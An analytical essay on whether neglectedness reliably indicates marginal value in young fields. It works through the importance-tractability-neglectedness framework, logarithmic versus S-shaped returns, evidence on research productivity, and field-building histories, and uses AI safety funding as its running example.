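# Limits of neglectedness as a guide to marginal value in young fields

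## What neglectedness means and why it is used

Neglectedness measures how few resources now go to a problem. It is usually written as 1/R, where R is the total resources, and its opposite is crowdedness. Donors and career advisers use the rule of thumb that, other things equal, an extra unit of money or work does more good where little has gone before. The rule is especially common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the uses of money and time that help others most. Critics of the rule think it misleads in young fields, where early effort may make later effort more productive.

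The first doctor to move to a town that has none treats the heart attacks and the difficult births. Once fifty doctors practise there, a fifty-first mostly shortens the waiting list. *How to make a difference*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the same point about rich countries, which already have plenty of doctors. The fifty-first doctor adds less than the first, even though both may be equally skilled and the profession as a whole may do enormous good.

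Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of money or work, given what others already contribute. It differs from average value, which is all the good done so far divided by all the resources spent. Suppose a health programme has spent $100m and saved 10,000 lives, an average of $10,000 per life. If another $1m would save only 20 more, the marginal cost is $50,000 per life, which is the figure a new donor should care about. Marginal value equals average value times elasticity, the percentage change in good done for a 1% change in resources. Here 1% more money saves 0.2% more lives, so the elasticity is 0.2, and the next dollar does 0.2 times as much good as the average dollar before it.

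### Beside importance and tractability

Neglectedness is normally considered alongside importance (how much good a full solution would do) and tractability (how easy it is to make progress on the problem), because having few people working on a problem is not enough reason to choose it. According to *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed these three criteria around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted it.

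Lead poisoning shows how importance, neglectedness and tractability work together. In *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, Oehlsen (2024) described how her employer, Open Philanthropy, assessed it. On importance, she cited an estimate of about 900,000 deaths a year. On neglectedness, she put relevant spending at $10–15m a year, and philanthropic spending at about 45 cents for each year of healthy life lost, roughly a hundredth of the figure for malaria or tuberculosis. The evidence on tractability included a campaign in Bangladesh against turmeric that traders had brightened with lead chromate. Testing, pressure on suppliers and government fines cut the share of contaminated samples from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021.

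Oehlsen is clear that the three criteria are proxies for good done per dollar, which Open Philanthropy uses when a direct estimate would be too difficult or too prone to error. The rule should therefore be judged by marginal value. If it favors a problem where the next dollar does less good, it is wrong in that case, however few people work on the problem.

### The decomposition

The quantitative version sits in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which calls the three factors scale, solvability and neglectedness:

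good done per extra unit of resources = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra unit)

The last factor is 1/R, where R is the number of dollars a problem receives. Adding a small amount d increases resources by the fraction d/R, or 1/R per dollar added. (Using percentages multiplies this by 100 for every problem, which doesn't affect comparisons.) One extra dollar is one ten-millionth of a $10m field and one hundred-millionth of a $100m field.

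The formula is also true whatever the world is like. "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel and leave good done per extra unit on both sides of the equation. The formula holds whether each dollar spent in a field achieves less or more than the one before, so it is no evidence for the rule.

Getting from the identity to the advice "prefer the smaller field" requires assuming that the middle factor does not vary systematically with R. If 1% more resources solves about the same share of a problem in a small field as in a large one, then a field with ten times the resources has a tenth of the marginal value. 80,000 Hours says that a problem with ten times the resources is roughly ten times harder to make progress on. The claim is based on logarithmic returns, according to a note to the guide, meaning that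 every doubling of resources adds the same amount of good. Cotton-Barratt had argued earlier that expected benefits should often be roughly logarithmic.

Diminishing returns alone would not give the factor of ten. If progress has a constant elasticity e with respect to resources R, it is proportional to R^e, and marginal value is proportional to R^(e − 1). With an elasticity of 0.5, a dollar does about 3.2 times as much good when the field has $10m as when it has $100m. At 0.9 it does only about 1.3 times as much, although returns still diminish. At 1 a dollar does the same good at both levels, and at 1.5 it does about 3.2 times as much good at $100m as at $10m.

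Wiebe (2019), in *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, proposed a simpler arrangement that makes this assumption explicit. He defines tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra dollar and drops the third factor from the product. Crowdedness is then a position on a curve of total good, and marginal value is the slope at that position. Whether the slope gets flatter or steeper further along has to be determined for each problem. Wiebe also objected to a remark by 80,000 Hours that heavy funding from governments and foundations makes childhood immunisation less likely to be a top opportunity for new donors. He replied that, strictly, this holds only with other things equal. Two problems can be ranked by their funding only if they are on the same curve.

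### Two problems, worked through

Suppose problem A receives $10m a year and problem B receives $100m. Solving either one would be worth 1,000 units of good, so each percent solved is worth 10 units. A donor's $100,000 would increase A's budget by 1% and B's by 0.1%.

| Case | Problem | Good per 1% solved | % solved per 1% more resources | % increase from $100,000 | Good done by $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
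| Equal middle factors | A ($10m) | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal middle factors | B ($100m) | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unequal middle factors | A ($10m) | 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Unequal middle factors | B ($100m) | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

When the middle factors are equal, the donation does ten times as much good in A, which matches the rule. In the unequal case it does twice as much good in B, even though B has ten times the money. B is the better choice whenever its middle factor is more than ten times A's.

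Differences of that size are not unusual. When 80,000 Hours replaced its qualitative scoring of solvability with a percentage, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gave two illustrations: doubling resources might cut the damage from an easy problem by 10–100%, and might solve only another 1% of a slow one. That gap of ten to a hundred times is enough to cancel or overturn a tenfold difference in funding. The organisation's scoring tables, which are logarithmic with two points for each factor of ten, give the same result. A problem with $10m in funding gets 8 points for neglectedness, and one with $100m gets 6. If doubling resources would solve 1% of the first problem and 10% of the second, they get 4 and 6 points for solvability, so both total 12.

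A low middle factor can also have different causes, because it equals the elasticity of progress multiplied by the share of the problem already solved. A young field that has solved 1% of its problem, with an elasticity of 1.5, has a middle factor of 0.015, while a field that has solved half of its problem, with an elasticity of only 0.2, has a middle factor of 0.1. The young field scores lower on solvability even though its progress responds far more strongly to new money.

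People know least about the middle factor. 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest of the three to score, because it requires a forecast, while the others can draw on present facts. Oehlsen similarly reports that many causes fall in a vague middle range on tractability and are hard to tell apart. When estimates of the middle factor are all similar, R largely determines the ranking.

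Even estimating R takes some judgment. Oehlsen's figure for lead leaves out private investment and basic research on how lead harms the body. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, by people consciously working on the problem. Its example is ageing, where most progress probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. It expects the solvability score to correct for leaving out indirect work, since extra direct work achieves less where indirect work has already tried the promising approaches. That is sensible, but it makes the result depend even more on solvability, the hardest factor to estimate. How broadly the problem is defined matters too. A narrow problem such as malaria tends to look more pressing than "global health", so an analyst has to use the same definition for scale and neglectedness.

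### Three meanings of "neglected"

Some of the disagreement about the rule comes from the word "neglected", which in the formula means only that few resources go to a problem. Whether they are too few also depends on how large the problem is and whether it can be solved. Ten people could be too many for a hopeless problem, even though it would count as neglected.

In ordinary speech, a neglected problem is one that gets less than it deserves. Wiebe pointed out that this meaning makes the rule of favoring neglected problems circular, because the rule is supposed to help find where extra money does the most good, but judging what a problem deserves requires already knowing how much good extra money would do. He preferred to call the amount of resources a problem already receives its "crowdedness", which does not invite this confusion.

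People also call a problem neglected when they value solving it more than others do. 80,000 Hours cites an argument that someone who cares about an issue X times more than the average person should expect about X times the impact, by their own lights, from working on it. Its example is the interests of future generations, which it thinks society dramatically undervalues. Such a difference in values can explain a lack of funding. Other donors may have stayed away because they do not care about the outcome, in which case their absence is little evidence of whether the work would succeed. If they share the goal and have looked closely, their absence is a warning. 80,000 Hours likewise says neglectedness is a good proxy only where others neglect an area for bad reasons.

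### Why the rule comes up in AI safety

AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, contains two fields that compete for many of the same donors and recruits. Technical alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. It includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. AI governance is research, policy design and advocacy on the laws, institutions and agreements that shape how AI is built and used, such as rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm, or ways for states to check that others are following a treaty. The two fields overlap in places. For example, controls built into computer chips are engineering work, but their purpose may be to make a law enforceable.

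People choosing between alignment research and policy work are likely to appeal to neglectedness. Both aim at much the same outcome, so it is hard to choose between them on importance. Tractability is guesswork for both, because nobody knows how much of the alignment problem another hundred researchers would solve, or how much another ten policy groups would influence a legislature. Staff and budgets can at least be counted roughly, so the choice comes down to which one has fewer people working on it.

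Donations to AI safety have grown very quickly. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, they were around $9m in 2017, while Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400m in 2025 and plans to spend more than $1bn in 2026. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $566m in total in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85bn in 2026, though these totals count some money twice because some funders give through others.

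Given that growth, the formula implies that a dollar given in 2025 did less than a fortieth as much good as a dollar given in 2017, if the other two factors stayed the same. The formula cannot yet rank the two fields, because Manifund's totals combine governance and technical work, and counting only philanthropic money leaves out whatever AI companies spend on aligning their own systems.

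## The case for diminishing returns

The rule assumes that a 1% increase in resources solves about the same share of a problem whether the field is large or small. Defenders of the rule have an argument for expecting this even of problems that nobody understands well, and the argument works best for the problems people know least about.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

Giving every child a laptop would be hard, but an analyst could estimate the cost fairly well. Nobody can say, even to within a factor of ten, how much work it would take to build an economical fusion reactor or settle a famous conjecture in mathematics. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt assumes that such a problem has a difficulty D, the amount of work that solves it completely, and that any less work achieves nothing. Being very unsure of D means,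 roughly, giving no tenfold range of values a probability above 30%.

For someone that unsure, a reasonable approximation gives every doubling of the cost the same probability. If D lies somewhere between x and y, the chance of having a solution by the time total spending reaches z is

P(D ≤ z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Expected benefit is this probability times the value of a solution, so it grows with the logarithm of spending. The slope of the curve is 1/(z × ln(y/x)), which makes marginal value proportional to 1/z. This is the 1/R of the neglectedness formula.

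The smooth curve describes the donor's beliefs. The problem itself goes from unsolved to solved in one step, and the returns look gradual only because nobody knows how much work that will take.

Suppose a solution costs between $1m and $10bn, with a 25% chance that the cost falls in each of the four orders of magnitude. The chance of success within the first $100m is then 50%. Raising spending from $100m to $200m covers another 0.30 of an order of magnitude, which adds 0.30/4, or 7.5 percentage points, to the chance of success estimated at the outset. But if the first $100m has failed, only two orders of magnitude remain, so the next $100m has a 0.30/2, or about 15%, chance of solving the problem. More generally, if spending z has not solved the problem, the chance of success per extra dollar is 1/(z × ln(y/z)), where y is the maximum possible cost.

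| Spent so far, without success | Chance that the next doubling solves it | Chance that the next $100,000 solves it | Chance that the next doubling solves it, if a solution had even odds of existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 10% | 0.14% | 4.3% |
| $100m | 15% | 0.022% | 5.0% |
| $1bn | 30% | 0.0043% | 6.0% |

The next $100,000 is worth six to seven times as much after $10m of failed spending as after $100m. This is less than the rule's factor of ten because failure rules out the low costs, which leaves a shorter range of possible costs. But failure is also evidence that the problem has no solution, which lowers the value of further spending. In the last column, a solution has a 50% chance of existing at the start, and $100m of failure reduces that to a third. The chance of success per doubling of spending is then nearly constant, and each tenfold increase in past spending divides the value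 of the next dollar by slightly more than eight.

The Global Priorities Project essay reaches a similar answer from a different starting point. Someone who has no idea of even the scale of a problem's difficulty could model that difficulty with a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail at the high end. The chance of success per extra unit is then α/z, where a larger α means a thinner tail. The theory doesn't determine α, though past problems might give some idea of its value.

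Applying this is complicated because z is everything spent to date, while people usually score neglectedness on annual budgets. A field that has spent $10m a year for forty years has the same z as one that spent $400m last year and nothing before, but it looks forty times more neglected on annual figures.

The approximation also fails when someone knows a limit on the difficulty. If a project includes a routine task that requires 1,000 units, no smaller total can succeed, and much of the probability may lie just above 1,000. If a slow but certain method would require 100,000 units, the probability of success jumps at that total. The example above has a minimum of $1m, so a donor who gives the first $500,000 has no chance of solving the problem unless someone else raises total spending above that minimum.

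### From one problem to a whole field

Most fields contain many problems. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, claimed that returns in such fields should also be roughly logarithmic "over a reasonable range". This claim is stronger than the one about a single problem, because the pattern should appear in actual returns as well as expected ones. It requires that the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude and are largely unrelated to their benefits. It also excludes fields in which one discovery matters far more than all the others.

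Returns should diminish if researchers solve the cheapest problems first. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $100,000 each, ten that cost $1m and ten that cost $10m, and every solution is worth one unit of good. The first $1m buys ten units, the next $10m ten more, and the next $100m the last ten. Good done per million dollars falls from 10 to 1 to 0.1.

Researchers rarely know the difficulties in advance, so Cotton-Barratt checked other ways of choosing which problems to work on. With full knowledge, researchers would start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of resources, and the middle of the curve would still be roughly logarithmic. If they knew nothing, they might work on every problem at once. He tried this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. When resources doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, marginal value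 fell by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

He doubts that the gap matters much in practice. It appears because everyone's effort concentrates on a shrinking list of open problems, whereas real fields tend to take on more questions as they grow. That is a fair reply, but it also raises a problem for the model, which assumes a fixed list. If solving one problem opens up other easy and valuable ones, returns need not fall as the model predicts.

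A simpler argument, which does not need logarithms, is that funders who can tell good projects from bad ones pay for the good ones first, so later money goes to worse projects. Suppose three projects cost $1m each and are worth 10, 6 and 1. A funder who ranks them correctly gets 10 from the first million, 6 from the second and 1 from the third. A funder who picks at random expects about 5.7 from each million, so expected returns are constant. How fast returns diminish therefore depends on how well funders can rank projects, and in a young field they have little information to rank them with. The argument also assumes that a project's value does not depend on which projects were funded before it.

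Returns must fall eventually. If donors could always save a life for $100, $1 trillion would save ten billion people, which is more than are alive. But this limit doesn't show whether returns have begun to fall in a field that spends $10m.

### Evidence from science and industry

Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns for science in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He inferred it from the historical record, in which resources for science had grown exponentially while the number of first-rate discoveries had grown linearly. Since the logarithm of an exponential is linear, this pattern fits discoveries growing with the logarithm of resources. Rescher attributed the pattern to the limits of scientific instruments, but Cotton-Barratt thinks this explanation applies only in fairly restricted domains. Cotton-Barratt came across Rescher's work only after his own model had made the same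 prediction.

Drug approvals in the United States also fit the prediction, having grown roughly linearly over time while resources grew exponentially. If returns had diminished more mildly, with approvals proportional to the square root of resources, approvals would have grown exponentially at half the rate of resources. But the fit does not identify the cause, because stricter approval rules would also make each new drug cost more. Cotton-Barratt accepts that using up the easy discoveries may not be the whole explanation.

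His other industrial example is the experience curve. Each time total production of a good doubles, its unit cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage, for instance from $100 to $80 and then to $64. Logarithmic returns would explain this if the effort put into learning is proportional to production and the effects of breakthroughs multiply, so that two breakthroughs that each halve the cost would together cut it to a quarter. Each doubling of production would then bring the same number of breakthroughs, and so the same percentage saving. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could have the same origin, since chip production has grown exponentially.

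Logarithmic growth in the number of breakthroughs supports the neglectedness rule less than it seems to, because output can still have increasing returns. If each breakthrough multiplies output, total output can be proportional to R^a, where R is the resources invested and a depends on how often breakthroughs come and how large they are. Marginal output then falls only if a is below 1, and returns increase when a is above 1.

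The law at least offers a way to estimate the middle factor from past progress. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, investment in medical research grows by 3% a year and the research adds about six months to healthy life expectancy each decade, so each 3% increase in total resources brings about 0.6 months. He also warns against crediting extra research with the full value of a discovery, because other people would probably have made it later and the extra money mostly brings the benefit forward.

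### The dispute over research productivity

The best-known evidence that research is getting harder comes from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines research productivity as an industry's output of ideas divided by its number of researchers, and reports declines in every area studied. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, attributes the paper's fame to its finding that improvements need ever more R&D across varied domains.

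A doubling is a percentage gain, however, so each doubling adds more than the last. When the working paper appeared, DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, agreed that progress was getting harder by this measure but asked why it should be the benchmark. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, calculated how much the result depends on the measure. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors added to a chip each year rose by a factor of about 1.16 million, while the number of researchers rose by a factor of 18. Research productivity fell 18-fold if an idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if it adds a fixed number. Bloom and colleagues call their own definition convenient, and say that in some ways a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

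The right unit for a donor is the good done, and whether percentage or absolute gains measure it better depends on the subject. One more transistor matters far less on a chip that already has a billion. Income is similar. DeLong points out that innovations add less to people's wellbeing as they get richer, so percentage gains may be the better measure. For lives saved, the absolute number matters.

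In their medical cases, Bloom and colleagues did use an absolute measure, years of life saved, and found that research productivity for heart disease and various cancers fell by factors of between 1.2 and 25.3. Guzey and colleagues object to the change of measure between cases. They argue that each added year of life should take more ideas than the last, and that on a logarithmic version of this assumption medical research became 1.2 times more productive. That may be a sensible way to count ideas, but the number of years of life that a donor's next million dollars will buy is still falling.

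The same critique contains further evidence for diminishing returns in absolute terms. It finds that crop yields, life expectancy and US total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) all grew linearly at best. Research effort was rising, so a steady absolute gain each year meant a smaller absolute gain per researcher. Transistors were the only clear exception. Guzey and colleagues would exclude total factor productivity altogether, with good reason, since it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982 while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. The remaining cases, crops and medicine, both support the defenders.

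These are established industries, though. In an interview that Guzey and colleagues cite, Nicholas Bloom said it was fairly obvious that individual areas slow down, and that the open question was whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. That slowdown is a reason to move money towards new fields, but it doesn't show whether a new field's tenth million achieves less than its first.

### The start of a field

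The theory offers the least guidance on that point. Cotton-Barratt says the logarithmic approximation can break down towards the beginning and end of a field. Early returns may be higher than it predicts, and late returns lower.

*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the principle on publication data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the size of the workforce. The data confirmed the principle except in the early phases of the disciplines, where a square-root law seemed to fit better.

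Square-root returns still diminish, but much more slowly than logarithmic returns. They correspond to an elasticity of 0.5, so a field with a tenth of the resources has about 3.2 times the marginal value instead of 10. The larger field cancels that advantage if it is a little more than three times as important or tractable.

A young field and a mature one can fall under different laws of diminishing returns. Suppose returns follow a square root up to $100m and become logarithmic after that, with no jump in marginal value at $100m. The next dollar at $10m is worth about 3.2 times the next dollar at $100m, which is worth 10 times the next dollar at $1bn. The next dollar is therefore worth about 32 times as much in the smallest field as in the largest, compared with 100 times under the rule.

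Relying heavily on the exact exponent would be a mistake, because the data cover two disciplines in one century, and Cotton-Barratt questions whether a count of first-rate contributors is a good proxy for progress. Wagner-Döbler also found that the ratio between workforce and first-rate contributors fluctuated widely. As with transistors, the result depends on what one counts. New formulas and theorems, counted without regard to quality, showed constant or even increasing returns.

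Defenders of the rule can accept that returns increase within a single organisation while it is small. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) reports survey data on German research groups in three scientific fields. Their output showed increasing returns over some ranges of size and at least constant returns elsewhere, so some groups would have gained from growing. A field with fifty groups can still have diminishing returns overall, because new money first brings the undersized groups up to an efficient size and then pays for additional groups working on less promising questions.

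If a field consists of one group of three people, the group's returns are the field's returns. The concession therefore covers exactly the youngest fields, and the disagreement is partly about how long that stage lasts. Critics think it can last long enough to make a whole field's returns S-shaped, increasing at first and diminishing later.

### What early work reveals

Early projects also show whether an area deserves more effort. 80,000 Hours' *Why I've come to think global priorities research is more important* (2020) suggests trying a project in an unexplored problem area to help find out whether more people should work there. This can be worthwhile even if the project itself seems unlikely to achieve much.

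Suppose spending in an area has a 10% chance of doing three times as much good per dollar as a donor's usual grants, and a 90% chance of doing none. An untested dollar there has an expected value of 0.3 usual dollars, so its direct effects don't justify spending it. But if a $1m pilot would show which case is true, and donors would move $50m into the area after a good result, that move would add as much good as another $100m in usual grants. With a 10% chance of a good result, the pilot's expected gain is $10m, ten times its cost, even if it helps nobody directly. The twentieth project in a well-studied field is much less likely to change where anyone gives.

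The size of the gain depends on what other people do with the result. If donors would move only $5m, the pilot just breaks even. If a good area produces a visibly good pilot only half the time, the $10m gain becomes $5m. If the results never reach the larger donors, the pilot provides no benefit of this kind.

Gaining information is a strong reason to spend early in a neglected area, but it is hard to reconcile with diminishing returns, where each dollar does less than the one before. In the example, a dollar spent in the neglected area before the pilot has an expected direct value of 0.3, while a dollar spent there after a successful pilot has a direct value of 3, ten times as much.

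## The case for increasing returns in young fields

Donors learn from a pilot where to send later money, which makes that money more valuable. The critics' claim is broader because it applies even when everyone already agrees that the area deserves attention.

Almost nobody works on the welfare of baitfish, or of the rodents that people feed to pet snakes. The Effective Altruism Forum user saulius (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes first seeing this neglect as an advantage and later as a disadvantage too. Whoever starts must build knowledge from scratch, probably found an organisation in which every employee is a beginner, and persuade supporters to care about a problem they have never heard of. Someone who wants to expand suicide hotlines, by contrast, can fund existing organisations and learn from the people who run them. saulius calls this a minor argument against new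 causes, which the value of information can outweigh. The argument also partly favours new causes, because one with no obvious way to help immediately may still be promising once somebody has done this initial work.

One commenter replied that the solvability score should already capture this. saulius agreed, but found the formula confusing to use for a new cause, where progress speeds up as resources grow. The formula fails for a cause with no resources, because any contribution is an infinite percentage increase.

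Economists call a curve convex where it steepens as resources grow (increasing returns) and concave where it flattens (diminishing returns). An S-shaped curve is convex at first and concave later.

### What early effort builds

Fixed costs are the simplest reason to expect a slow start. Registering an organisation, for example, takes about as much work for two employees as for fifty. But once donors have covered a fixed cost, it no longer affects what further donations achieve. Suppose a group must spend $500,000 before it achieves anything, and after that every $100,000 produces one unit of good. Its average rises from 0.5 units per $100,000 at a budget of $1m to 0.91 at $5.5m, but the next $100,000 produces one unit at either size.

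Specialisation can raise the value of the next dollar. In a one-person organisation, that person does the research, the accounts and the fundraising. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, quoted by a commenter on saulius's post, argues that the fifth employee of a small charity can easily add more than the fourth. Fields can specialise too, since a community of sixty researchers, unlike one of six, can keep one person busy solely with building datasets for the others.

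The remaining mechanisms work mainly across groups, so they bear more directly on the returns of a whole field. One is the stock of shared tools and methods. The same comment thread quotes Caspar Oesterheld's guess that in most causes the first $10,000 is spent on setting priorities, organising, or interventions that later turn out to be poor choices. Later workers don't need to repeat those mistakes. In bioethics, a shared text mattered a great deal. A 1972 survey of American medical schools found that none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% did. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, quotes the historian Robert Baker as saying that teachers suddenly needed a textbook, doctors had not written one, and the bioethicists' *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* was available.

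Trained people are another shared stock, because some of them go on to train others. Ten mentors can supervise thirty newcomers if each takes three. If ten of those newcomers become mentors, the next round has room for sixty. A donor who offered to pay for sixty places in the first round would have found supervision for only thirty.

Legitimacy is harder to measure, and a field can easily lose it. Cryonics, the practice of preserving people at low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive them, has preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. Muehlhauser suggests that its early advocates hurt its growth by seeking popular attention before doing much technical work and by disparaging scientists in the neighbouring field of cryobiology. According to a history written by a cryonicist, cryobiologists responded by keeping cryonicists out of their professional societies. Molecular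 nanotechnology, a proposal to build objects atom by atom, had similar trouble with chemists. Muehlhauser acknowledges that both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims are doubtful. If he is right about the hostility, though, the early work made later work less productive, the reverse of the effect that produces increasing returns.

Finally, a field can have network effects, where each participant gains from the presence of others. The sixth group in a field can exchange results with five others, and the eleventh with ten. Feng gives technical standards and social norms as further examples, which work better as more people adopt them. The gain is limited because most pairs of groups in a large field have little to tell each other.

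Feng also argues that solar power is still near the start of its growth phase, despite a record $386bn of investment in renewable energy in the first half of 2025. This example is weaker because falling panel prices show only that the industry as a whole became more productive. A donor needs to know how much faster prices would fall with slightly more money.

### An S-shaped curve, worked through

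A simple formula for S-shaped returns is

share of the problem solved = R²/(R² + K²)

where R is in millions of dollars and K is the amount that solves half the problem. The value of the next million is the slope of this curve, 2RK²/(R² + K²)². With K = 100, the numbers are as follows.

| Resources R ($m) | Share solved | Average per $1m | Marginal value per $1m | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
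| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 2.0 |
| 58 | 25% | 0.0043 | 0.0065 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 80% | 0.0040 | 0.0016 | 0.4 |
| 400 | 94% | 0.0024 | 0.0003 | 0.1 |

Marginal value rises until R reaches K/√3, or about $58m, then falls. If two equally important fields both follow this curve, one with $10m and the other with $200m, the rule implies that the next dollar does twenty times as much good in the smaller field. On the curve, it does only about 1.2 times as much. In the 80,000 Hours formula, an extra 1% of resources solves about sixteen times as large a share of the problem in the bigger field, which nearly cancels the twentyfold difference in 1/R.

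On this curve, a field with less than about $8m is a worse choice for the next dollar than the $200m field. At $1m, the next dollar does an eighth as much good as it would in the $200m field, whereas the rule predicts two hundred times as much. The rule can also overrate crowded fields. Between $200m and $400m, marginal value falls by a factor of nearly six, while 1/R only halves.

The example shows how far wrong the rule could be, but it is not evidence that real fields follow such a curve. That evidence has to come from the fields themselves. The result also depends heavily on the exponent. If the formula used R and K instead of their squares, returns would diminish from the first dollar, and the $10m field would have about 7 times the marginal value of the $200m field. With cubes, the $200m field would have about 5 times the marginal value of the $10m field.

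### Why the best next dollar can lead to the wrong place

When all returns diminish, donors can find the best allocation by giving each dollar to whatever does the most good at the margin, because no later dollar to a project is worth more than an earlier one. Where returns increase, this procedure can fail because donors may pass over a project whose first dollars do little, even if funding it fully would do the most good.

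Suppose a donor has $100m and two options. One is a steady programme that does 0.003 units of good per $1m, however much it receives. The other is an empty field on the curve above, where solving the whole problem is worth one unit. The first dollar would achieve almost nothing in the empty field, so a donor deciding one dollar at a time gives it to the steady programme, then does the same with the rest, producing 0.3 units in total. Putting the whole $100m into the empty field would have produced 0.5 units.

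The better choice depends on the size of the budget. A donor with $10m would get 0.03 units from the steady programme and 0.01 from the empty field. Spending the whole budget on the empty field is better only above about $33m. The marginal return there would overtake the steady programme's after about $16m of spending, but a donor who always funds the option with the highest marginal return would never reach that point.

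Such decisions are sensitive to small changes in the estimates. The new field's average return is at most 0.005 per million. A donor with a large budget should give the new field nothing if the steady programme returns 0.0051, but about $102m if it returns 0.0049. Under diminishing returns, a slightly better estimate would justify only a slightly larger grant.

On the same curve, a budget below about $141m achieves more in one empty field than split evenly between two identical ones. For example, $100m solves 0.5 units if it all goes to one field, but 0.4 if it is split, with 20% of each problem solved. saulius likewise warns against starting too many causes with high set-up costs. Coefficient Giving has recently made some large early bets. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its update on spending in 2026, reports that it approved $160m for Resolution, a new alignment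 research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving cites high conviction as its reason, but gives no estimate of how returns change with size.

Small donors face a coordination problem. If ten donors with $10m each pick ten different empty fields, they produce about 0.1 units in total, and if they all pick the same one they produce 0.5. A donor who goes in alone gets 0.01 units for $10m, a third of what the steady programme would yield, while a donor who joins nine others adds about 0.05. A donor who expects the others to stay out can therefore sensibly stay out too, even though all ten would prefer to go in together. A pledge that takes effect only if the total reaches a target would remove most of the risk. Donors need such arrangements much less under diminishing returns, because whoever arrives next can look for the best remaining opportunity.

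The philosopher William MacAskill, in an interview that saulius quotes, used similar reasoning to favour work on AI over work on war between great powers. People had already paid to build the infrastructure for AI work, whereas nobody quite knew what to do about war. He took that uncertainty as a sign that work on war was in the early part of an S-curve. He may be right, but people would also not know what to do in a field where nothing can be done.

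### What the history of young fields can show

In a study for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, Muehlhauser looked at how young fields had grown and found that the obvious methods, such as conferences, fellowships, professorships and research centres, often work. Bioethics is his most detailed case. By his estimate, funders spent $10–20m from the late 1960s through the 1970s and probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics. Within three years of its founding, one of the centres they paid for had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. When government commissions and courts took up questions such as the treatment of dying patients, bioethicists were the recognised experts.

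The funders were also lucky. The American Medical Association had largely left ethics to each doctor's conscience, which gave outsiders an opening. In Europe, where medical societies kept their authority over the subject, bioethicists had much less influence. Returns to the same spending can evidently follow very different curves. Muehlhauser takes no view on whether the change was good, and a field's growth is only a proxy for the good it does.

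The economic analysis of law gives some support to both sides, because it suggests that returns to building a field can increase while returns to its research questions diminish. Henry Manne, a law professor, organised seminars that 40% of American federal judges had attended by 1990, and a fellowship that placed 16 of its 33 fellows in academic jobs. Those programmes created an audience and a workforce for later research, as the critics would expect. But the research was easiest at the start. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled winning tenure for pointing out that in bankruptcy a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

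The best comparison within one field comes from conservative legal advocacy in the United States. Donors put millions of dollars into law firms organised by region, which depended on local businesses and achieved little. A 1980 report explained what had gone wrong, and foundations moved their money to firms organised around issues and principles. The newer firms won important Supreme Court cases, and none of the older ones came close to their record. By the donors' standards, money given after the early failure did more good than money given before it. However, the two generations of firms worked in different decades, so learning may not explain the whole difference.

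Environmentalism is a reason not to assume that early funders caused a field's growth. The movement had two full-time lobbyists in Washington in 1969 and its leading groups had 40 by 1975, but Muehlhauser thinks large funders drove this growth less than in most of his other cases. Public concern had risen quickly, with the share of Americans who named pollution as a priority for government going from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970.

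He also chose his cases for their resemblance to AI risk research in 2016 and for their useful histories, rather than at random. Fields that fail early rarely have their histories written, so the cases of cryonics and nanotechnology probably understate how often early funding fails.

The growth of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, raises the same difficulty. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger traces the programme to a $250,000 grant in 2019, when it was a side project of people connected with a student initiative at Stanford. The first cohort had 5 fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The programme now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and admits 4–7% of applicants. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

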